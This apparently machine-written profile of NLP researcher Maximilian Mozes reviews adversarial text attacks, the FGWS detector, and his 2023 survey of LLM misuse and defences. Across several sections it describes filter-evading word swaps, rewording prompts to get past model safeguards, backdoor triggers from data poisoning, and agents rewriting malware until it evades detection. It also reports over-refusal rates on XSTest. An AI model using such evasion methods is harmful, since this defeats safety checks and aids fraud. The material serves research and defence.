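# Maximilian Mozes on the misuse of language models and the sources of their reasoning

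## Who is Maximilian Mozes, and what did his research on adversarial text find?

Maximilian Mozes is a computer scientist in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Much of his research is about how people can fool or misuse language software, and how to defend against this. He received a bachelor's degree from the Technical University of Munich in 2019 and a PhD from University College London (UCL) in 2024, supervised by Lewis Griffin and Bennett Kleinberg. UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime supported his two 2021 papers on adversarial text. He also interned at Spotify Research, where he worked on moderating podcasts, and then at Google Research, where he worked on measuring the safety of dialogue with language models. His homepage, whose newest entries are from 2025, lists him as a senior research scientist at Cohere, a company that builds language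 models.

His earliest papers, written with Kleinberg, were about anonymising text and detecting deception in it. He then worked with co-authors on adversarial text, and after that on a 2023 survey of illicit uses of language models, a method for training safety classifiers from fewer than a hundred examples, and a 2024 study of which training documents models draw on when they reason. In 2025 he co-wrote *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* with Lisa Alazraki, the first author, and four others. The NeurIPS conference selected it as a spotlight paper.

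### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It generates text by repeating this prediction. The text it first learns from is called its pretraining data. Developers often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose.

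One such purpose is classification, which means assigning a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative. A text classifier computes a probability for each label and picks the most probable one. That label's probability is the classifier's confidence. Mozes and his co-authors mostly attacked RoBERTa, a 2019 model pretrained to fill in blanked-out words, after fine-tuning it on film reviews.

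An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, intending to preserve its meaning, so that a model gets it wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. In text, a reader can see every swapped word, so it matters a great deal whether the meaning really stayed the same. A word-level attack replaces only single words. The attacker usually doesn't need to see inside the classifier, and can instead try swaps, check the classifier's confidence after each one and keep those that lower it. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) point out in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* that someone could use this method to get hateful posts past a content filter.

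### Frequency-guided word substitutions

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), the first of the 2021 conference papers, starts from a regularity in word-level attacks. The team ran four attacks on classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Two were simple baselines. RANDOM replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms from the WordNet database. PRIORITIZED also chooses words at random, but picks the synonym that does the most damage to the classifier's prediction. The other two came from other research groups and were state of the art at the time. GENETIC breeds successive generations of altered texts, and PWWS ranks possible swaps by how much each word matters to the prediction and how much damage its best synonym does.

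The researchers then counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the classifier's training data. On IMDb, a dataset of full-length film reviews, the words PWWS replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.9, or roughly 1,000 occurrences, while their substitutes had a mean of 4.4, or roughly 80 occurrences. The difference was large, with a Cohen's d (a standardised measure of the difference between two means) of 1.0, above the 0.8 usually considered large.

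All four attacks showed the same tendency on both datasets. It was strongest for RANDOM (d = 1.6 on IMDb), even though RANDOM does not use the classifier's output. That suggests the gap comes largely from the synonym lists. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so an algorithm that picks from a list will tend to pick a rarer word. Some of the substitutes never occur in the training data. Excluding them hardly changes the gap for PWWS on IMDb (0.9), but reduces it from 0.9 to 0.4 on SST-2, a dataset of much shorter snippets from film reviews.

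Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) uses this tendency to detect adversarial text. Let φ(x) be the log frequency of a word x in the training data, and let X be the incoming text.

1. Mark every word in X with φ(x) < δ, where δ is a frequency threshold. These are the suspiciously rare words.
2. For each marked word, gather its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a map of words in which words with similar uses lie close together. Take the most frequent candidate and swap it in, provided it is more frequent than the word already there. Call the new text X′.
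3. Run the classifier on both texts. Let y be the label it predicted for X. If its confidence in y falls by more than a second threshold γ between X and X′, flag X as adversarial.

In one example from the paper, RoBERTa labels the text "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the label flips to negative at 56.3%. Both new words are rare, so FGWS replaces them with their most frequent near-synonyms, which are "smart" and "sweet". The classifier labels the restored text positive at 99.9%. Its confidence in the negative label it gave the altered text has dropped from 56.3% to about 0.1%, so FGWS flags that text for any γ below 0.56.

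Ordinary text also contains rare words, but replacing them with more common synonyms seldom changes how a classifier labels a review. When the team made the same substitutions in unaltered reviews, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points on IMDb and fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points on SST-2.

The researchers chose δ by attacking a validation set with PRIORITIZED and comparing how well different thresholds worked. They set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the clean validation texts. They compared FGWS with DISP, a detector that Zhou and colleagues published in 2019. DISP uses one fine-tuned copy of the language model BERT to spot altered words and another to guess the originals. In the table below, F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

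| Dataset and attack | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS | Attacks caught, DISP | Attacks caught, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, RANDOM | 73.6 | 86.6 | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| IMDb, PRIORITIZED | 89.0 | 91.4 | 87.8% | 92.0% |
| IMDb, GENETIC | 78.3 | 85.4 | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 75.4 | 82.3 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| SST-2, RANDOM | 74.4 | 71.0 | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| SST-2, PRIORITIZED | 76.3 | 80.3 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
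| SST-2, GENETIC | 67.7 | 67.7 | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 69.6 | 74.2 | 59.6% | 65.6% |

The method's results are respectable given that it has no neural network of its own, but the two main figures in the abstract both come from baseline attacks. The F1 of up to 91.4% is for PRIORITIZED, which the team had also used to tune δ. The lead over DISP of up to 13.0 points is for RANDOM, which barely reduces RoBERTa's accuracy (still 87.3% on the altered IMDb reviews). The lead is smaller against GENETIC and PWWS, the two attacks a defender would worry about. It is about 7 points on IMDb, and on SST-2 it is 4.6 points for PWWS and zero for GENETIC.

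The false alarms are a more serious problem. FGWS flagged 9.3% of clean IMDb reviews and 11.4% of clean SST-2 snippets, while DISP flagged 9.4% and 11.9%. The researchers tested both detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, a mix no real service receives. If one review in a hundred were an attack, about 92% of the alarms would be false at the rates for PWWS attacks on IMDb.

A separate comparison shows that FGWS's performance depends on its use of word frequency. The team built a cruder detector that replaces only words missing from the training vocabulary, using randomly chosen related words. Against PWWS on IMDb, with an older type of neural network as the classifier, it scored an F1 of 45.4, while FGWS scored 83.9. The team could not settle how FGWS would fare against attacks that avoid rare words. In a preliminary trial, they limited the attacks to substitutes about as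 common as the original words, and the attacks became much weaker because they had too few candidates. A person with a good vocabulary might be able to avoid rare words without weakening the attack.

### People as attackers

By 2020, other researchers had shown that many algorithmic attacks break the rule about preserving meaning or produce bad grammar. "Odoriferous", for example, is a poor synonym for "sweet" in a film review. If nobody can write valid word-level examples, the threat is smaller than the published success rates imply. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to try writing them.

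The researchers recruited 43 crowdworkers and trained each one on three warm-up tasks. The workers then changed individual words in IMDb reviews, trying to flip RoBERTa's classification while preserving the sentiment and grammar. The interface showed the classifier's confidence after every change and highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. This produced 170 usable reviews, and the researchers ran four algorithms on the same set: GENETIC, TextFooler (which replaces the most important words first), BAE (which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap) and SememePSO (which searches over words that share units of meaning). A separate group of people then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness.

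| Attacker | Flipped the label | Successful examples that kept their sentiment | Mean queries per valid success | Reviews with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| GENETIC | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

The figure for sentiment is surprisingly low. The workers had explicit instructions to preserve sentiment, yet raters thought it had changed in 42% of their successes, so in those cases the classifier's new label was arguably correct. Multiplying the first two columns shows that people produced a valid adversarial example in about 28% of attempts, and TextFooler in about 92%. Keeping the meaning was the hard part for the workers, who flipped the label 86% of the time in one of the warm-up tasks, where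 they could ignore meaning and grammar.

Raters' naturalness scores for successful human-generated examples did not differ significantly from those for any of the algorithms. This is weak evidence that they are equally natural, because only about 50 human examples both succeeded and preserved sentiment, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference in either direction. Even equal scores would not show that the human examples read naturally. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later study of algorithmic attacks, readers suspected a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals.

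People's one clear advantage was that they queried the classifier only 10.9 times on average, while the algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of queries. That count leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting. Measuring how much each word matters takes about one query per word, and a typical IMDb review has about 160 words, so a fairer total might be around 170. That is still far fewer than GENETIC or SememePSO needed, but more than half of what BAE needed. Mozes and colleagues add that the comparison may also mislead because nobody can ask a person to try thousands of variants. The workers took nearly two hours on average to complete four reviews.

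An attack's efficiency still matters to a defender, because a service can notice or block someone who submits thousands of near-identical texts, while ten submissions look like ordinary use.

The 2022 follow-up used the same data to compare human and algorithmic substitutions, keeping only the examples that preserved sentiment. Mozes and colleagues found that humans replaced sentiment-bearing words slightly more often than the algorithms did, and chose substitutes closer in meaning than those of every attack except GENETIC. Humans also made most of their changes at the start and end of a review. Most important for FGWS, their substitutes were closer in frequency to the words they replaced. The frequency gap was d = 0.2 for humans, 0.5 for GENETIC and BAE, and 0.8 for TextFooler and SememePSO. On average, a human's substitute was a little over half as common as the original word, while TextFooler's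 was about a twelfth as common.

FGWS should therefore do badly against human attackers, though this is an inference, since the follow-up does not report testing it on the human examples. One worker changed "the dullest movies" to "the simplest movies", and if "simplest" is common enough to be above δ, FGWS ignores it. The frequency gaps in the human examples varied a great deal from word to word, so FGWS would still have detected some swaps that used rare words. But the gap it relies on is weak in these examples because people choose substitutes from their own vocabulary, which contains few words as rare as "odoriferous". This explanation also fits the earlier result for RANDOM.

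### Frequency-based detection after 2021

Other groups have since tested FGWS against attacks that its designers had not tried, and the results are consistent with that inference. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from four attacks and four datasets and held the false alarm rate at 10%. On IMDb with BERT as the classifier, FGWS caught 88.2% of PWWS attacks but only 62.1% of BAE attacks. It caught 84.6% of ordinary TextFooler attacks and 72.6% of those from a version with a stricter similarity rule. On the short SST-2 texts, it caught 34.7% of BAE attacks. Yoo and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's reliance on rare words, which these subtler attacks use less. Their own detector, RDE, flags texts whose internal representation in the classifier is unusual, and it came first in 29 of 30 comparisons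 on a summary measure of detection.

Some of the misses may reflect flaws in the attack rather than the detector. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people to relabel SST-2 texts that BAE had altered. Of the texts that their detector missed, 60% had really changed sentiment. In one, "bright sheen" had become "bad sheen", which makes the text an ordinary negative review, so failing to flag it is not an error.

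FGWS has also held up where more sophisticated detectors have not. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, when the classifier still has low confidence in the new label, and Yin and colleagues found that several detectors depend on that low confidence. When they let the attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence, RDE's F1 against TextFooler on SST-2 fell from 72.8 to 45.0, while that of FGWS went from 72.8 to 72.0. Yoo and colleagues saw the same pattern, with FGWS improving slightly against stronger attacks, presumably because those attacks change more words and so introduce more rare ones. But against the high-confidence version of BAE on SST-2, the share of attacks that FGWS caught fell from 37.6% to 20.4%, and Yin and colleagues judged the method "not effective enough in general".

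Word frequency was useful for repairing attacked texts as well as detecting them. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) randomly replaced a share of the words in suspect texts before classifying them. Choosing the replacements partly by word frequency raised accuracy on both attacked and clean texts. This randomisation step contributed more than any other part of their defence.

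Newer detectors mostly keep the last step of FGWS and change the first. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mask important words, let a language model fill the gaps, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. They report better detection than FGWS, but their method needs full access to the classifier's weights, whereas FGWS needs only its outputs and a table of word counts. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not need the weights. It uses a model pretrained to tell original words from replaced ones to find the words that fit their context worst, masks them, and measures how much the classifier's confidence shifts. This takes two queries, the same as FGWS. The method still looks for words that seem out of place, and nobody has yet reported how well it works on the 170 reviews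 that people altered by hand.

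## What misuse of language models did the 2023 survey describe?

In August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, Mozes, Xuanli He, Kleinberg and Griffin released *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey of research on how people could misuse language models and how developers could prevent it. They wanted to make developers and new users aware of the security problems. The survey reviews 93 papers, most by other researchers, and contains no experiments of its own. Mozes discussed it that September on the podcast Data Skeptic (2023).

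The authors chose the papers from their own knowledge of the field, without a systematic search. Another team could have chosen a noticeably different list, and the number of papers on a threat does not show how often it occurs.

In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas. Some of those risks, such as biased output or environmental harm from training, can arise without anyone misusing the model. The 2023 survey covers only illicit uses, but it treats defences and their failures as separate categories.

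### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

The survey uses three categories. A threat is a harm that a language model makes possible, a prevention measure is a technique meant to stop it, and a vulnerability is a flaw in that technique that can let the threat return.

In phishing, for example, a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. A model that can write such messages is a threat, so the developer trains it to refuse requests for them. That training will not cover every way of asking, which leaves a vulnerability. Criminals who find a wording that works can get phishing emails from the model again. The developer then fixes that vulnerability, and criminals look for another.

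The survey takes its idea of a vulnerability from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which lists three kinds: flaws (unintended functions caused by poor design or coding mistakes), features (intended functions that attackers misuse) and user errors. The survey covers only the flaws that an imperfect prevention measure leaves behind.

This definition simplifies the loop, but it leaves out cases where the attacker does not need to break anything. An email asking a colleague to look at an attachment reads the same whether or not the sender is honest, and a model that writes it is working as intended. The Centre would call this the misuse of a feature. Several of the recent cases below fit this description.

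### Fraud and impersonation

The survey's main example of fraud is a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell, who used OpenAI's GPT models to write phishing emails addressed to 600 British Members of Parliament. Hazell gave the model each member's Wikipedia article to personalise the email. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails in about two hours for $10. The survey notes that the paper contains only sample emails and no quantitative evaluation. The paper therefore showed that personalised phishing had become cheap, but not that it worked. A study by Kang and colleagues, which the survey discusses under vulnerabilities, provides a little more evidence. Human raters judged how convincing and how personalised the scam emails from several models were, and ChatGPT scored highly on both.

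Later researchers tested whether people fall for such emails. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers who expected targeted marketing. An automated tool searched the web for information about each person, then used a language model to write an email based on that information.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
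|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The gap between 12% and 54% is large enough to take seriously even in a small trial. The tie between AI and the experts is less certain, because the groups averaged about 25 people and the true rates could easily differ by twenty percentage points. The volunteers had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. The trial also went through one cycle of the loop the survey describes. The researchers got past the models' safeguards by rewording requests and trying again, and the models never refused to gather information on a target.

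A second experiment, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), suggests why the emails work. Participants found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. Better personalised AI-written emails also seemed less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.49). These results are based on ratings rather than clicks, and the archive emails were a weaker comparison than the expert-written ones in Heiding's trial.

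OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less obviously foreign. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. The operation ran romance, investment and fake-police frauds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

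The largest documented case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the service as fully human and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. It hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and nothing in any single conversation revealed the fraud. The case does not really fit the survey's loop, because the studio didn't need a jailbreak.

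FBI figures give some idea of scale. The bureau's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count AI separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI (about 2%), and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4%). The average loss in an AI complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that the AI figures may be too low, which is likely, since victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message. But the figures cover AI in general, so they presumably include cloned voices and fake video, which the survey left aside.

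Later evidence supports the concern about fraud best. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) describes AI, encryption and proxies as expanding cybercrime, and ASIS International cites Europol's finding that fraud is now the fastest-growing area of organised crime. It is still unclear how much extra fraud AI has caused, because fraud could have grown for several reasons at once.

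### Malware

The survey's evidence on malware, software built to damage or break into computers, was thinner. It cites articles showing that models could write malicious code, and warns that criminals who cannot program could now produce it. It also cites two tools sold to criminals in 2023, WormGPT and FraudGPT, as proof that criminals were already adopting the technology. Its sources for these, a security company's blog and a news site, show that somebody was selling the tools, but not that the tools worked. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model that was already weak by 2023 standards.

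By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts that the team rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. There is reason for some caution about this increase, because the team included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, devised the risk score itself, and says better detection may explain part of it.

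The data also bear on the survey's concern about unskilled criminals. Guru and colleagues found that an account holder's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), so less skilled users were appearing among the riskier accounts. However, Claude itself had graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

The survey discusses models as writers of text and code that a person then uses, not as agents that carry out attacks themselves. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents ran much of its phishing, checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until it passed. Anthropic also found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had broken into a software provider and taken data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly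 all of the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they may not reflect typical misuse. Guru and colleagues found that such uses were still uncommon, with only 54 of the 832 accounts using Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

### Scientific misconduct

For misconduct, the survey relies mostly on a 2023 study in which Khalil and Er found that essays by ChatGPT tended to pass plagiarism checkers. This result is weak because plagiarism checkers look for passages that match existing documents, so newly composed sentences will usually pass. The study showed that universities had the wrong tool for detecting such essays, but it did not measure how many students were cheating.

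The survey includes plagiarism because it damages the integrity of science, though its authors concede that it is not necessarily a crime. "Illicit" in the title therefore has to mean something like "against the rules". Models can now do far more academic work than they could in 2023. In one case in Anthropic's report, Claude drafted a virology grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Whether that counts as misconduct depends on the funder's rules.

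### Misinformation

The two main studies of misinformation are the most careful experiments in the survey's account of threats. Kreps and colleagues (2022) had three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, write 20 news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They asked crowdworkers to rate the credibility of these stories and a *New York Times* article. Most readers found all of the articles credible, and only the smallest model's stories scored significantly lower than the *Times*. In a second experiment, on immigration, readers found stories more credible when they matched their politics. The researchers had picked the best outputs by hand for both experiments, so they repeated the first with unfiltered stories. The two larger models again scored higher than the smallest, with no detectable difference between them.

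Spitale and colleagues (2023) compared tweets by GPT-3 with real ones on subjects such as vaccines and 5G. Participants could not tell which were which. They spotted false tweets more often when people had written them, and recognised true tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them. GPT-3 was therefore better than people at both informing and misleading readers. The survey emphasises misuse and gives too little weight to the finding that GPT-3 was better at informing them.

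Both studies measured how people judged a text that researchers showed them. A propagandist also has to get people to see the text, and to change what they think or do.

Recent campaigns suggest that getting propaganda seen is harder than producing it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had supported covert campaigns about American technology policy. OpenAI rated one campaign Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far such operations spread, and saw little or no engagement with most of its posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that a Russian campaign built around a fake Israeli think tank also reached fairly small audiences.

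A second, more successful Russian group used ChatGPT differently, mainly to write reports to its own superiors. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed the group, which had set up a research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the group also used ChatGPT to create some fake leaked documents, but that much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees who did not know whom they worked for.

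The survey was right that propagandists would use language models, but the evidence that this has given them much more influence is weak. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports might never include a competent campaign that used an open model.

### Memorization and data poisoning

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could use this to recover names, phone numbers and email addresses. Their later work found that larger models memorise more, and that passages are easier to extract when they are repeated in the training data or when the prompt includes more of the original text. According to the survey, one open model with six billion parameters correctly completed almost 60% of the training passages the researchers tried.

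Lukas and colleagues (2023) studied how language models leak personal details. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on law cases, emails and healthcare reviews, then sampled text from the models. On the law cases, GPT-2 Large reproduced 23% of the personal details in its training data, and 30% of the details it produced were genuine. These rates are high, but they come from a small model deliberately trained on sensitive documents, so they do not show how often criminals extract useful information from commercial systems.

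Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. It can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. In the survey's example, a poisoned classifier labels any review negative if it mentions James Bond. Yan and colleagues (2023) steered the opinions of a chat model by poisoning 1% of the data used to train it to follow instructions.

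The survey gives one example under "data poisoning in the real world." Huynh and Hardouin edited an open model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then uploaded it to a public library of models under a misleading name. This isn't really data poisoning, because they changed the finished model directly, not its training data. It is good evidence of a related problem, that people may download a tampered model without knowing it.

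Extracting memorised data and poisoning a model do not fit the taxonomy well. The survey's abstract describes threats as arising from the "generative capabilities" of language models, which suits a phishing email or a fake news story, but extraction targets the training set and poisoning targets the model itself. They would not fit under vulnerabilities either, because the survey uses that term only for flaws in prevention measures, and a model can memorise its data or learn from poisoned examples before anyone has tried to prevent it. The National Cyber Security Centre's broader definition of a vulnerability would have covered both.

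The reports on actual misuse in 2026 do not support either concern, but they are a poor test. A company that monitors its customers' conversations would not notice someone planting web pages for a future model to learn from. Anthropic did find personal data leaking in another way. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of generating training data by feeding Claude their users' conversations, which included the names and email addresses of hundreds of people.

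### Biological weapons and other omissions

Anthropic's 2026 report sorts misuse into seven areas. Three of them (cyber operations, influence operations, and scams and fraud) closely match threats among the survey's six. The survey has no section on the other four, which are surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here meaning copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers without permission).

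The survey has no section on biological or chemical weapons, which is its most conspicuous gap because much of the later debate about dangerous AI concerns them. Its reference list does include a 2023 paper by Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes on a language model that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

So far the evidence on biology is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Most earlier laboratory studies were very small or short, so this trial is the best available evidence on beginners. It counts against the simplest version of the fear, that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a weapon maker.

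It is less informative about trained scientists using newer models. Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers hid their identity or location while using Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. The company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, involving older models, it judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with analysis and study design. But it says it can no longer be sure that its current models would give little help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research.

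### Peer review and the authors' outlook

Of the 93 papers in the survey, 43 had not passed peer review. The proportion differed greatly between the three categories.

| Category | Papers | Not peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 36 | 9 (25%) |
| Prevention measures | 42 | 22 (52%) |
| Vulnerabilities | 15 | 12 (80%) |

The work on vulnerabilities was probably the least reviewed because so much of it was only months old. Mozes and his co-authors argue that the field should keep peer review and use it to decide which problems are most pressing. They also cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who want regulators to rely on peer-reviewed work and worry that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from existing harms.

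Peer review has been a slow way to set priorities. Heiding's trial appeared in a journal in February 2026, but the models that wrote its emails dated from 2024. The most direct evidence of misuse now comes from AI companies' reports, which no journal reviews and outsiders cannot easily check, since only the companies hold the conversations. The authors' concern about unreviewed evidence therefore applies at least as much now as in 2023, but waiting for journals would mean ignoring most of what investigators know.

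The survey raised two concerns about the future. One was personalization, in which a model tailors its writing to a particular reader. The survey drew on work by Kirk and colleagues, who had warned of dependency, loss of privacy and political polarization. The phishing experiments and the dating apps support this concern, at least for fraud. Some users of those apps told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

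The other was that a flood of convincing machine-written text would make people distrust online media in general. The authors cite CounterCloud, a 2023 project that ran a disinformation site with no human involvement, as a sign that the technology was ready. OpenAI's reports measure how far a campaign spread, not what its readers now think of honest news, so they can't show whether trust has fallen as a result.

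## Which defences did the survey assess, and where did they fail?

The survey covers seven prevention measures. Two concern training data, one countering poisoning and the other memorization. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and safety instructions act on the model's behaviour, while content filters and detectors of AI-written text act on its output. The seventh is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses before criminals do.

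### Poisoning and memorization

Most defences against poisoning try to find the trigger, the phrase that sets off the planted behaviour. ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, is based on much the same idea as FGWS, that an attacker's words look out of place. It removes each word of an input in turn, and leaves the word out if a language model then rates the rest as much more probable. IMBERT, by Xuanli He (one of the survey's authors) and colleagues, looks for words with an unusually large influence on the prediction. It reduced the success rate of some attacks by as much as 97%. Both methods are designed for attacks that insert extra words. Researchers had mostly tested such defences on models the size of BERT, far smaller than the LLMs in the rest of the survey.

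He and Mozes later tried a different approach with Ansh Arora and three others. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), they average the weights of a backdoored model with those of other models, for example from public libraries, hypothesising that this weakens the backdoor. The other models may have backdoors too, as long as these differ from the first model's.

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that removing duplicate passages from the training data reduces memorization. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. When Lukas and colleagues applied it to the GPT-2 model that had reproduced 23% of the personal details in the law cases it was trained on, the share fell to about 3%. Privacy methods tend to make a model less accurate, which gives developers a reason to avoid them.

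### Human feedback and safety instructions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the LLM to write answers that the second model scores highly. Bai and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make models both helpful and harmless, but found a trade-off between the two. Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured one form of this trade-off with XSTest, a set of 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. LLaMA-2 fully refused almost 40% of them, and GPT-4 refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues think the models rely too heavily on words like "weapon". A model that reacts to vocabulary will probably also miss some harmful requests phrased in innocent words.

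Another defence, which takes fewer resources, is to put safety instructions in the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model to avoid stereotypes made its answers less biased, but only in models with about 22 billion parameters or more. They tested for bias, so their results are little evidence that such instructions would stop a user who wants the model to misbehave and can write instructions too.

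### Red teaming and detectors of AI-written text

In an earlier study, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful language out of models of several types and sizes. A model that wrote 16 answers and returned the least harmful one was the hardest to attack, but every type failed sometimes. Perez and colleagues (2022) automated the attacks, using one copy of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for another. When they simply prompted the attacking copy, 3.7% of the replies were offensive, and training it with reinforcement learning raised this to about 40%. A low failure rate in red teaming may therefore only mean that the attackers were weak.

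Detectors of AI-written text did badly outside the laboratory. In 2023 OpenAI trained one on text from 34 language models and reported an AUC of 0.97 on text similar to the training data, but 0.66 on a set of unfamiliar text. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. Developers can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but paraphrasing can remove it. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors often mistook the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output, which is a serious fault in a tool for catching student cheating.

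### Agile text classifiers

A content filter is a classifier that checks text for material that a policy forbids. The survey covers filters only briefly, but Mozes had worked on them during his Google internship, which led to *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023).

The usual filter at the time was a single classifier used for all forums. The toxicity model in Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, was trained on hundreds of millions of human judgements. But forums have different rules, and both rules and language change, as they did with COVID-19. A forum whose policy differs from the one behind the classifier has to accept worse results or collect thousands of new labels, and then collect more when its rules or users' language change again.

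Mozes and colleagues used prompt-tuning to reduce the number of labels. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers in the case of Google's PaLM 62B. Prompt-tuning places a few extra vectors in front of the text, and training works as follows:

1. Start with ten vectors copied from common tokens.
2. Feed in the ten vectors and a labelled comment, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".
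3. Adjust the ten vectors to make the correct answer more probable, leaving the model's own 62 billion weights alone.
4. Go through the training examples 20 times, and keep the version that does best on separate validation examples.

This method trains only 81,920 numbers, and a training run took one to four hours. One copy of the model can serve many policies, each with its own vectors.

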